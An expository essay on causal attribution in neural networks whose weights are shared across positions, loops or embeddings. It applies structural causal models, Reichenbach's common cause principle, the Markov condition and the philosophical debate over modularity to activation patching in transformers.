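# Causal Attribution in Neural Networks with Shared Weights

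## Shared weights, activations and causal graphs

Causal attribution in a neural network means crediting part of the network's output to one of its internal components. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, usually do this by changing the value one component produces, letting the rest of the network run as before and measuring how much the output changes. They take this reasoning from causal inference and treat the network as a graph in which components are nodes and arrows run from causes to effects.

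Such a graph doesn't show that many of its separate nodes use the same weights, the numbers set by training. A language model applies the same matrices to every word of a prompt, and some recent models also run the text through the same layers several times. This makes it less clear what it means to credit an effect to one node, because other nodes in the same computation use the same weights.

### Weights and activations

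A weight, or parameter, determines how a network computes and stays the same for every input. An activation is a value the network computes for one particular input. For example, a network that only halves its input has one weight, 0.5, and its activation for the input 8 is 4.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the version in common use. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in an embedding matrix. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice:

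x_mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes how much to take from every position up to the current one, multiplies the vectors there by a learned matrix and adds their weighted sum to the stream at the current position. These proportions are called "attention weights" in the literature, but they count as activations here because they depend on the input. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, multiplying the vector by one matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function and multiplying the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the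 model turns these into probabilities for the next token.

### Where networks share weights

Weight sharing, or tying, means that a network uses the same weights in more than one place in its computation. *Invariant-Based Weight Sharing for Message Passing* (2026) traces the idea to 1980s work by David Rumelhart and colleagues.

The most common form of weight sharing in a transformer is across token positions. Vaswani and colleagues apply the feed-forward block to each position "separately and identically", with different parameters in each layer. Processing a thousand-token prompt therefore uses each layer's feed-forward matrices a thousand times. The matrices inside the attention heads are also the same at every position.

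Image networks did something similar long before. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across a picture, so that the weights which respond to an edge in the top left corner also respond to an edge in the bottom right. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, extend the idea from grids to arbitrary graphs. In their planetary example, one function g computes the force that planet j exerts on planet i, and a second function f updates planet i from its own state and the sum of those forces:

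x_i' = f(x_i, Σ_j g(x_i, x_j))

The same g serves every pair of planets. For objects joined by springs, one such message function runs once for each spring.

Looped transformers apply the same weights at several depths. *Loop Dropout* (2026) writes the computation as h_t = F(h_{t−1}; W), where F is a block of layers, W its weights and t the number of the loop. The Ouro models studied there loop four times by default. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) traces the design back to the Neural GPU and the Universal Transformer, and it has recently appeared in products. Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, has 24 layers in four blocks of six. According to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), the two middle blocks run three times each, which makes 48 layer applications in total. The model activates 3.4 billion parameters per token, or 5.4 billion counting repeats. The Chinese company Z.ai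 runs a block of 28 layers twice in its flagship GLM-5.4, as described in kv.by's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*. Z.ai adapted the model from an already trained GLM-5, so those layers were originally trained to run only once.

The weights alone do not determine the order in which they are used. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, distinguish full-stack looping, which runs the whole stack before repeating it, from per-layer looping, which repeats each layer before moving to the next. With two layers P and Q and two loops, full-stack looping gives P, Q, P, Q, while per-layer looping gives P, P, Q, Q. Sharing can also be partial. Ekbote and colleagues add a different small correction to the shared matrix in each loop. In models with 300 million parameters, these corrections increased the non-embedding parameter count by only 1.1 to 4.3 percent. They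 helped little with two loops but clearly helped with four or eight.

The remaining form is weight tying, which Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, define as setting the unembedding matrix equal to the transpose of the embedding matrix. The model then uses one table both to look up the vector of an incoming token and to score candidates for the next one. GPT-2 and Gemma tie the two matrices, as do Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Qwen3 models from 8 billion parameters up, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 keep them separate. Tying reduces the parameter count proportionally most in small models. In Pythia 70M, which does not tie them, the two matrices hold over 73 percent of all parameters. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) still describes tying as standard among small and medium models, with Llama-3.2 and SmolLM2 as examples.

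These arrangements differ in ways that matter for causation. When a feed-forward matrix is applied at two token positions, the two uses run in parallel, and neither receives the other's output within that layer. In a loop, the second use operates on the output of the first. With tied embeddings, one use is at the network's input and the other at its output, and they perform different functions.

### From a forward pass to a causal graph

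A structural causal model computes variables from their direct causes, using a separate equation for each that can be replaced without changing the others. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition in four parts. Exogenous variables U come from outside the model, and the model computes the endogenous variables V. A set of functions F contains one equation for each endogenous variable, and a probability distribution over U specifies how often each outside condition occurs. The values of U determine the values of all variables in V.

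The causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another when the first is a direct cause of the second. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, derive the arrows from the equations. Y is a parent of X if, for at least one setting of all the other variables, a change in Y alone changes the value that X's equation returns.

An intervention sets a variable, or replaces its equation, and leaves all other equations unchanged. The usual notation is do(Z = z'), which replaces the equation for Z with the constant z' and removes every arrow into Z. For example, holding a barometer's needle still by hand is an intervention. The needle no longer depends on air pressure, and the weather is unaffected.

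A forward pass, meaning one run of a network from input to output, fits this definition almost without adjustment. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, state as a proposition that every feedforward network has a corresponding structural causal model, in which the neurons are the variables and causes outside the network drive the input layer. McGrath and colleagues make the same point in a heading, "the compute graph is the causal graph". They treat the prompt as exogenous and the activations and output logits as endogenous. Each attention or feed-forward output has its own node at every layer and token position. No arrow runs from a later position to an earlier one, because the model masks out later tokens when it computes attention.

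The weights are in neither set of variables. McGrath and colleagues write the transformer's equations with the dependence on the parameters "left implicit". The equation for a feed-forward node takes in a vector and returns a vector, and the weight matrices are constants inside it. This is a reasonable choice for someone who studies one trained network on many prompts, since the weights never change between prompts and so cannot show up as parents on the test that Geiger and colleagues use. However, *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) notes that whether a variable counts as exogenous or endogenous depends on where one draws the boundary of the system and what one can manipulate. Someone who edits or retrains the network can manipulate its weights, and so has a reason to move the boundary and include mechanism variables, which stand for the equations themselves.

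A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, so its causal graph contains cycles if each component is drawn only once. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that such cyclic models can be ambiguous, so they unfold the network in time, with a separate node for each step. A looped transformer can be unrolled in the same way. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), p layers that run L times unroll into a transformer of pL layers. The unrolled graph has no cycles, but it has L nodes for each layer of the stored network.

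What happens to the weights in this step is easy to see in the small network that Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses as an illustration:

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

A looped network and an ordinary three-layer network have the same graph, the chain X → H1 → H2 → Y. In the looped network, f1 and f2 are the same function with the same weights, while in the ordinary network they are different functions.

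### How activation patching works

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure using prompts about landmarks.

1. Choose a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted prompt that differs in the one respect under study, "The Louvre is in".
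2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. The favoured next token is "Rome".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
4. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches a chosen place, say the feed-forward output of layer 10 at the last token, overwrite the value there with the one saved from the clean run. The model computes everything downstream from the new value.
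5. Compare the patched output with the other two, then repeat for other layers, positions or heads.

Asiaee expresses the result as a recovery score, (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), limited to the range 0 to 1. Suppose the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch. The recovery is then 5/8, or about 63 percent.

Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction, called noising, tests whether the behaviour needs the activation. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two can give quite different results. They also stress that patching only locates what differs between the prompts. If one prompt names the Colosseum and the other the Louvre, patching can locate where the model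 handles the landmark. Finding where it handles the language would require prompts in different languages, such as English and Italian.

In causal terms, the patch is a do-intervention on one node. Causal abstraction uses the same operation, called an interchange intervention, to test whether a simpler causal model predicts the results of matching interventions on the network. A layer, a position and, where needed, a head number identify the activation to patch, which is the output of a single use of the weights. The patch does not change the matrices of layer 10, which still produce their ordinary outputs at every other position.

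### A network with one shared weight

A network with a single weight is enough to show what the graph omits. Its input is a pair of numbers, x1 and x2, which one can think of as sitting at two token positions. The same weight w multiplies each of them, and the output combines the results:

A = w·x1

B = w·x2

Y = A + B + A·B

Let w = 2, x1 = 1 and x2 = 3. Then A = 2, B = 6 and Y = 2 + 6 + 12 = 20. The product A·B contributes 12 of the 20 and depends on both A and B. It represents the many places where a transformer multiplies activations together, as attention does when it scales vectors by proportions that are themselves activations.

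As a structural causal model, the network has x1 and x2 as exogenous variables and A, B and Y as endogenous ones. With the weight filled in, the equations for A and B are A = 2·x1 and B = 2·x2. The graph has four arrows, x1 → A, x2 → B, A → Y and B → Y, so A and B are connected only through their common effect, Y. A network with two separately trained weights that both happened to equal 2 would have the same equations and the same four arrows. Because the arrows alone don't show whether weights are shared, Battaglia and colleagues have to mark shared weights with arrows of the same colour when they draw convolutional and recurrent layers.

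The arrow diagram of A, B and Y does not show that the same w produces both A and B. This omission may matter because w looks like a common cause of A and B, and causal theorists usually include common causes in the graph. Without them, the causal Markov condition can fail. This condition is the assumption that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. However, one could argue that w is a constant and belongs in the diagram no more than the number 2 does.

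## Common causes and screening off in a deterministic network

Whether w is a common cause of A and B depends on the cases being compared. Differences in w can make A and B vary together across networks, but not across inputs to a single trained network, where w is always 2. The principles that connect causes with correlations make this distinction precise.

### Reichenbach's principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that correlations have causal explanations in a book that came out in 1956, after his death. Suppose that two events L and M happen together more often than chance would produce, so that p(L and M) > p(L)·p(M), and that neither causes the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), there is then an earlier event T, their common cause, which satisfies four conditions:

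p(L and M | T) = p(L | T)·p(M | T)

p(L and M | not T) = p(L | not T)·p(M | not T)

p(L | T) > p(L | not T)

p(M | T) > p(M | not T)

The two equations express what Reichenbach called screening off. Once one knows whether T happened, learning about L gives no further information about M.

His example is a touring theatre troupe whose leading lady (L) and leading man (M) sometimes fall ill on the same night. They usually eat at the same restaurant, where the food is tainted (T) one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17 percent of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9 percent of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3 percent. On nights with tainted food, both are ill 64 percent of the time, which equals 0.8 × 0.8, so their illnesses are uncorrelated on those nights.

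The definition also requires that T and its absence both have a probability above zero. This requirement alone excludes constants. If w = 2 in every case under study, there are no cases without w = 2 to compare with, so w is not a common cause in Reichenbach's sense.

The principle also extends from events to variables with many values, but one must then hold all the common causes fixed together at their exact values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) notes that a coarse version of a common cause that records only whether it is high or low will generally fail to screen off its effects from each other.

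### The Markov condition, d-separation and faithfulness

The causal Markov condition extends the idea to a whole graph. Stated exactly, every variable is independent, given its parents, of all other variables except its descendants, which are those it affects directly or through others. In a graph without cycles, this is equivalent to a formula for the joint probability, which is the product of p(variable | parents) over all variables. For a barometer the formula is:

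p(pressure, needle, storm) = p(pressure)·p(needle | pressure)·p(storm | pressure)

Someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the coming storm from the needle.

A graphical test called d-separation identifies the independences that follow from the Markov condition. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and a collider is a variable on the path that the arrows on both sides point into. Holding a set of variables fixed blocks a path if the set contains a non-collider on it. A collider also blocks the path, unless the set contains the collider or one of its descendants. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are d-separated, and the Markov condition implies that they are independent given the set.

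In the running example, the only path between A and B goes through Y, which is a collider, so A and B are d-separated unless we condition on Y. Among runs where Y = 20, however, A = 2 forces B to be 6, because 2 + B + 2B = 20. Studying only the prompts that a model answers correctly similarly selects on the output, and can create correlations between components that don't influence each other.

Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that the only independences are those the Markov condition implies. It fails when effects cancel. Let F = 2E + U, where U is independent noise, and let G = F − 2E. Then G = U, so G is independent of E even though two paths of arrows lead from E to G. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in linear models the parameter values that produce such violations have measure zero, so a random choice of parameters would almost never produce one. This result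 is less reassuring for neural networks, because training does not choose weights at random.

### Three populations

All of these definitions refer to probabilities, and the probabilities need a population. In social science its members might be American adults, with education and income as the variables. For a neural network, each member is one run, which combines a set of weights with an input. One can let the inputs vary, or the weights, or both. (Nancy Cartwright's argument about reference classes, part of the dispute over modularity, also turns on this choice.)

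Most interpretability research studies one trained network on many prompts. With w fixed at 2, the covariance of the two activations is

Cov(A, B) = Cov(2·x1, 2·x2) = 4·Cov(x1, x2)

If the inputs are independent, A and B are too. The weight scales up a correlation that the inputs already have, but it cannot create one.

Suppose many trained networks receive the same input, x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, and w is 1 in half of the networks and 3 in the other half. A researcher could get such a population by training a model repeatedly from different random starting points. The pair (A, B) is then either (1, 3) or (3, 9), so the two activations are perfectly correlated, and w is their common cause.

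If weights and inputs both vary, and w, x1 and x2 are independent of one another, the covariance follows from the definition:

E[A·B] = E[w²·x1·x2] = E[w²]·E[x1]·E[x2]

E[A]·E[B] = E[w]²·E[x1]·E[x2]

Cov(A, B) = E[A·B] − E[A]·E[B] = Var(w)·E[x1]·E[x2]

If w is 1 or 3 with equal probability, then E[w] = 2, E[w²] = 5 and Var(w) = 1. For input means of 1 and 3, the covariance of A and B is 1 × 1 × 3 = 3. This covariance is zero when w is held at either value, so w screens A off from B.

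| Population | Value of w | Cov(A, B), independent inputs with means 1 and 3 | Is w a common cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network, many inputs | 2 | 0 | No |
| Many trained networks, one input | 1 or 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Many trained networks, many inputs | 1 or 3 | 3 | Yes |

The last two rows have the same covariance, but varying the inputs weakens the correlation. If each input has a variance of 1, the correlation between A and B falls from 1 to about 0.33.

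The formula also gives zero whenever one of the inputs has a mean of zero, but A and B can still be dependent. Suppose x1 and x2 are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. A and B are then uncorrelated, but they always have the same absolute value, which is w. A researcher who checks only linear correlations would miss the common cause.

A correlation between A and B across trained networks also does not prove that they share weights. If they had separate weights w1 and w2, the same derivation would give a covariance of Cov(w1, w2)·E[x1]·E[x2]. Tying the weights makes their correlation perfect, but two separate weights in one network may well be correlated across training runs too, because they learn from the same data.

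Checkpoints saved during a single training run are even worse evidence. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so both tend to be high at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that successive years are not independent draws from a stable distribution, and that a correlation in such a sample need not reflect one in the underlying probabilities. Successive checkpoints are not independent draws from a stable distribution either, so any two activations that drift upward during training will look correlated.

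Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that the Markov condition holds if each variable is a function of its parents and an error term, and the error terms are independent of one another. An error term stands for everything the graph omits. In a population of different networks, a graph that omits w leaves it in the error terms of both A and B, so those terms are not independent. Adding w as a parent of both A and B repairs the graph, as does drawing a double-headed arrow between them, the usual sign for an omitted common cause.

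### Shared activations and correlated inputs

Components can also share an activation, and this is a common cause even within one trained network. The most widespread case is in attention. How much a head takes from each position depends on how well a query, computed at the current position, matches that position's key. What the head takes is the position's value. Separate matrices produce the queries, keys and values. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, introduced grouped-query attention, which divides the query heads into groups and gives each group a single set of keys and values, so that the model has less data to load from memory for every new token. *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) gives the equations for head i in group g, where X holds the vectors at all positions:

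K_g = X·W_g^K,  V_g = X·W_g^V,  Q_i = X·W_i^Q

head_i = Attention(Q_i, K_g, V_g)

*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes sharing keys and values among query heads as "all but ubiquitous" in recent open models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), each layer has 28 query heads and 4 sets of keys and values, so seven query heads share each set.

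The heads in a group share both the matrix W_g^K and its output. Grouped-query attention computes K_g once and several heads read it, so the graph needs one node for K_g with an arrow to every head in the group. By contrast, a matrix applied at two token positions produces two different keys, each with its own node. Lorenz and Tull (2023), in *Causal models in string diagrams*, draw variables as wires and mechanisms as boxes, with an explicit copy operation wherever several boxes read one variable. In this notation, a shared activation is one wire that branches, while a shared weight would be the same box drawn twice.

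A simple case shows how this affects correlations. Suppose two heads output q1·K and q2·K, where q1, q2 and K are independent numbers. Their covariance is Var(K)·E[q1]·E[q2], the earlier formula with K in place of w. But K changes from prompt to prompt, so the correlation appears even in the population that interpretability researchers normally use, where Var(w) is zero.

Experimenters have to decide whether a patch should reach the whole group, because replacing K_g changes what every head in the group reads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by patching the output of a single query head. It uses TransformerLens, which makes a separate copy of the key and value weights for each query head. The TransformerLens graph therefore has several key nodes where the model has only one, and these nodes are equal unless someone intervenes.

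Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, patched keys for individual heads in Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text. Each image was a strip of panels with a letter inside a shape, and the prompt asked for the letter inside a particular shape, such as the star. Four query heads share each set of keys in this model, but the patch changes the keys for one head and leaves the other three with the originals. When the eight most influential heads received keys from a different image, the model output the letter in its own image at the position where the other image had the star in 83.1 percent of cases. Each patch replaces the value on one arrow out of K_g without changing K_g itself. Researchers can therefore attribute effects to separate heads even when those heads have a common cause.

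Inputs are another source of correlation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume in their attribution method that input features don't cause one another but may have a hidden common cause in whatever process generated the data, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph do. Words in one prompt are similar, since they come from one writer with one subject. If x1 and x2 are correlated and w is independent of both, the covariance has two parts:

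Cov(A, B) = Var(w)·E[x1]·E[x2] + E[w²]·Cov(x1, x2)

Only the second part remains when w is fixed. With the earlier values for w and an input covariance of 0.5, the parts are 3 and 2.5. In a single network with w = 2, the total would be 4 × 0.5 = 2, and all of it would come from the inputs.

### What determinism changes

One well-known objection to the Markov condition depends on chance. Cartwright imagined a factory whose process produces a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant whenever it does. Given that the process has started, the chemical and the pollutant appear together with probability 0.8, whereas screening off would require 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Nothing further can be held fixed to remove the correlation, because the process is genuinely random. A forward pass contains no such randomness, since the same weights and prompt give the same activations.

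In a deterministic network, the Markov condition holds trivially for every variable whose parents are all in the graph, because the parents fix its value. Once x1 = 1 and w = 2, for example, A equals 2 with certainty, and no other variable can make that more or less likely. The condition therefore constrains only the variables without parents, which it requires to be independent of one another. These are the inputs, and also the weights if they vary.

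Faithfulness, however, fails. Among runs of the single trained network with x1 = 1, A is always 2, so it can't correlate with Y. Faithfulness implies that they should correlate, because fixing x1 does not block the arrow from A to Y. A method that infers arrows from correlations would delete this one. That would be a mistake, because with B at 6, intervening to set A to 3 instead of 2 raises Y from 20 to 27.

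For individual neurons this hardly matters, since the architecture already supplies the arrows. It matters when researchers define higher-level variables, such as an average over many activations, and want to know how those are connected. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, show with a simple case that there may be no suitable graph. Take a list of variables V = (V1, ..., Vn), their mean m, and a later variable Z = m + N, where N is independent noise. Three facts hold:

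- Given m, the list V gives no further information about Z.
- Given V, the mean m gives no further information about Z, because V already determines m.
- V and m together do give information about Z.

No graph can match all three facts through d-separation. If fixing m separates Z from V, and fixing V separates Z from m, then the rules of d-separation imply that Z is separated from both with nothing fixed, which contradicts the third fact. The natural graph, V → m → Z, satisfies the Markov condition but not faithfulness.

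Garrabrant and colleagues propose a remedy that starts from independent sources of variation, called factors, instead of arrows. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. When we condition on an event, the history must also include any factors that the event links to those already in the set. For example, if two coins are known to have landed the same way, the history of each includes both. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors. The paper's main theorem is that this holds exactly when the variables are independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent.

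In the example with the mean, this gives the right answer in all three cases. Once V is fixed, m cannot vary, so its history is empty and overlaps with nothing. The definition also handles w without a special rule for constants. If w varies between networks, the history of A is {w, x1} and that of B is {w, x2}, so they overlap. If w has only one possible value, it isn't needed to determine anything, so the histories are {x1} and {x2}, which don't overlap. The theory covers only variables with finitely many values, and the paper mentions neural network interpretability as an application of interest but does not develop it.

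### Which methods a common cause can mislead

Any method that only observes activations can mistake a common cause for influence. One such method is the linear probe, which *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) describes as a linear classifier trained on a network's intermediate representations to test what information they encode. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. If two heads read the same keys, a probe on one may recover information that only the other passes to the output.

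Holding a suspected common cause K fixed doesn't fully settle whether K is a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* notes that meeting Reichenbach's conditions is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a common cause. A correlation that disappears when K is fixed is as compatible with a causal chain running through K as it is with K being a common cause.

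Which common causes can confound causal attribution depends on the population. Within one trained network, they are correlated inputs and shared activations. Shared weights are an additional common cause only in comparisons between networks.

An intervention removes confounding by common causes for the variable it sets. Patching A cuts the arrows from w and x1 into A. In the population with a fixed input, where B = 3·A in every network, a probe could predict B perfectly from A, but setting A to 5 would leave B unchanged. Randomised drug trials rely on the same logic, because a coin toss replaces everything that would otherwise decide who takes the drug. Network researchers have a further advantage because they can run the same network on the same prompt with and without the change.

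This protection covers only methods that intervene. *Through the Bottleneck* also uses a score that takes less compute. It measures how much a corrupted input changes an internal vector and multiplies this by the resulting drop in the output probability. The score never restores the original vector to see whether the output recovers, so the paper treats it as correlational.

Patching A also leaves the arrow from w to B in place. Raising A by 1 raises Y by 1 + B. When x2 = 3, this increase is 4 in a network with w = 1 and 10 in a network with w = 3. The measured effect of A is causal in both networks, but its size depends on the shared weight through B. Mediation analysis, which divides an effect among intermediate variables, therefore needs further assumptions.

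## The dispute over modularity

A researcher who sets A to 3 in the running example learns the effect of A alone only if the equation for B stays at B = 2·x2. Modularity is the assumption that one can change each causal equation without changing any other. Every use of activation patching relies on this assumption. Philosophers disagree about whether all causal systems are modular, and some of the best-known counterexamples are machines in which one part does several jobs, much as a shared weight does.

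### From modularity to the Markov condition

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward tied modularity to the idea that causes are handles for moving their effects. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argued that anyone who holds this view of causation must also accept the causal Markov condition. Kitajima (北島), in *ベイジアンネットワーク、共通原因、そして因果的マルコフ条件*, a Japanese paper on Bayesian networks and common causes, reconstructs the argument, which runs as follows:

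1. If two variables are correlated, one causes the other or they have a common cause.
2. X causes Y if Y changes when someone intervenes to change X.
3. An intervention on X leaves every causal relation that does not involve X as it was. This is modularity.
4. Therefore a variable with causes in the graph is independent, given its direct causes, of each variable it does not affect.
5. By premise 1, a variable without causes in the graph is also independent of each variable it does not affect.
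6. Steps 4 and 5 together amount to the causal Markov condition.

A barometer illustrates step 4, the main step of the argument. On days with the same air pressure, the needle still varies a little because of friction or a knock to the case. These leftover causes move the needle just as an experimenter's hand would. Moving it by hand does not change the weather, so the leftover variation should also be unrelated to storms. The reasoning assumes that the needle has leftover causes and that they affect nothing else in the system.

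Daniel Steel objected to step 6. The Markov condition requires a variable to be independent of all its non-effects taken together, but steps 4 and 5 establish only that it is independent of each one separately. Kitajima says that Hausman and Woodward define the condition correctly on one page and restate it in the weaker form on the next, under the same name. Steel's counterexample has three two-valued variables with no arrows between them. Their first values have probabilities 1/2, 2/5 and 5/16. Any two of the variables are independent, but all three first values occur together with probability 1/32, whereas full independence requires 1/16.

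A shared weight can create the same gap. Suppose A = w·x1 and B = w·x2, where w is +1 in half of a population of networks and −1 in the other half, x1 and x2 are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and all three are independent. A researcher omits w from the graph and draws only x1 → A and x2 → B. Given x1, A is independent of x2. It is also independent of B, because B is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the value of w. But x2 and B together determine w, since w = B/x2, and w and x1 determine A. For example, if x1 and x2 are both 1 and B is −1, A must be −1. The graph passes every pairwise test but violates the Markov condition, so testing variables two at a time won't reveal the omitted weight.

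Kitajima proves that if every variable has at least one arrow attached to it, premise 1 and a version of step 4 that covers all the non-effects jointly are together equivalent to the Markov condition. Using this version would close the gap in the argument, but its defenders would then have to derive joint independence from modularity.

Cartwright's *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two* (2002) attacked the argument more broadly. Hausman and Woodward replied in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), where they conceded that these comments had exposed gaps. They rebuilt their central argument but left many of Cartwright's objections about causation and manipulation unanswered. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they added that violations of the Markov condition would conflict with a widely shared expectation that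 correlations don't arise spontaneously. In *From metaphysics to method* (2006), Cartwright called the proof invalid and objected that its premise is about testing, since it says that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test. She also argued that causal claims can be testable in this way without the Markov condition.

Patching supports her view on testability, since it gives the right answer about A and B even where omitting w makes the Markov condition fail. The dispute matters much less for a single trained network, because the condition then constrains only the inputs. *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau, 2025) bases a general account of causal inference on a similar requirement, recursive laws with independent exogenous causes.

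### Replaceable laws and separate causes

Even if the Markov condition does not depend on modularity, patching does. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, points out that the word covers two different claims. A small linear system is enough to tell them apart:

x1 = u1

x2 = a·x1 + u2

x3 = b·x1 + c·x2 + u3

One claim is that each law can be replaced separately, so there could be another system in which x2 = 5 but the laws for x1 and x3 are the same. The other is that each effect has a separate cause, so u2 can move x2 through its whole range without disturbing u1 or u3. Cartwright calls a linear deterministic system with separate causes "epistemically convenient" if the u terms are independent of one another and none of them is always zero. An experimenter can then vary u2 alone and observe x3. She doubts that natural systems always meet these conditions.

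Her main example is a toaster. Heat expands a sensor, which closes a circuit. A solenoid then attracts a catch, the catch releases a lever, and the lever pushes the toast rack open. The lever's movement causes the rack's movement, but because the rack is bolted to the lever, nothing can move the rack alone while the toaster is intact.

The carburettor in Cartwright's *Causation* is even closer to a network with shared weights. One law gives the airflow as a function of the air pressure in the chamber, with a parameter β. Another gives that pressure as a function of the pistons' suction and the throttle setting, with a parameter σ. Both β and σ depend on the geometry of the chamber, as do the parameters of the laws for the fuel, so an engineer who reshapes the chamber to change one law changes the others. The design is deliberate, because a separate mechanism for every causal connection would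 waste space and materials. Weight tying saves parameters in much the same way. In A = w·x1 and B = w·x2, w corresponds to the chamber's geometry.

Judea Pearl defended modularity on the ground that counterfactual questions would otherwise be ambiguous, because whether x2 would have been different if x1 had been different depends on what one holds fixed. Cartwright replies with a case in which one common cause, v, is fully responsible for both x1 and x2, and nothing else can vary x1. If one adopts the rule that any change in x1 must come from a change in v, the answer is unambiguously yes. That answer is sensible for some purposes, but it does not mean that x1 causes x2. Cartwright grants that Pearl's rule, which changes x1 and leaves everything else alone, may identify causes correctly in modular systems, but she denies that systems where the rule cannot be applied have no causal laws.

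The running example takes the same form when the inputs stay at 1 and 3 and only w varies across training runs. If A had been 3 instead of 2 because training ended with w = 3, B would have been 9 instead of 6, but if a patch had set A to 3, B would still have been 6. The network differs from Cartwright's case in that someone can change A without changing w, the common cause.

### Toasters of one design, toasters from one factory

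Hausman answered examples like the toaster by arguing that the complete cause of any effect includes many helping factors and the absence of many disturbances, and that two effects are unlikely to share all of them. The bolts, for instance, might be a cause that affects only the rack. Cartwright thinks this confuses the causes at work inside a toaster with the facts that make it a toaster of that design. Even if the bolting counts as a cause, it can serve as a separate one only if it varies independently of the other helping factors, and it is unclear in which collection of toasters it would.

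If the collection contains only toasters that meet the design, every rack is bolted on. The bolting has probability 1 and is trivially independent of everything else, but it never varies, so there is no variation to learn from. If the collection is a factory's output, some racks will be badly attached, so the bolting will vary. But the faults may be correlated, because a careless shift might also misplace the sensor.

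The same dilemma is sharper for a network with tied weights. Let w_A be the weight at its first use and w_B the weight at its second. In one trained network both equal 2 on every prompt, so they are independent only in the trivial sense, because neither varies. Across training runs they vary but are always equal, so no run can produce a network with w_A = 3 and w_B = 2. Cartwright could only suspect that factory faults would be correlated, but the architecture guarantees that w_A and w_B are.

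Cartwright also rejects appealing to an imaginary collection of toasters in which the bolting varies, because saying what the rack would do in each one requires already knowing the causal facts in question. This objection is weaker for software, because a researcher can build an untied copy of the network, set w_A to 3, leave w_B at 2 and run it. It is harder to justify applying the result to the original. Cartwright insists that causal questions about levers and racks make sense only for a particular design, and the untied copy has a different design.

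Woodward also defended modularity by appealing to experiments. He holds that experiments reveal causes because causal claims are about what manipulation would do. Cartwright answers with the placebo effect. Giving patients a drug may also make them hopeful, and hope may help them recover. Medical researchers give the control group a dummy treatment that should raise the same hopes, and compare the groups, rather than look for a way to deliver the drug without the hope. An experimenter therefore doesn't need to change a cause by itself to test it, as long as the effects of the other routes to the outcome are known or balanced out.

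This reply helps less with a shared weight. Changing w affects Y through both A and B, so isolating the effect through A requires removing the effect through B. Cartwright's calculation is for linear systems, where the effect through B is a fixed amount that can be subtracted. In the running example, which contains the product A·B, the effect through B depends on the value of A. Removing it would mean holding B fixed while A changes, which requires patching an activation anyway.

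### Independent causal mechanisms

Machine learning has its own version of modularity, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others.

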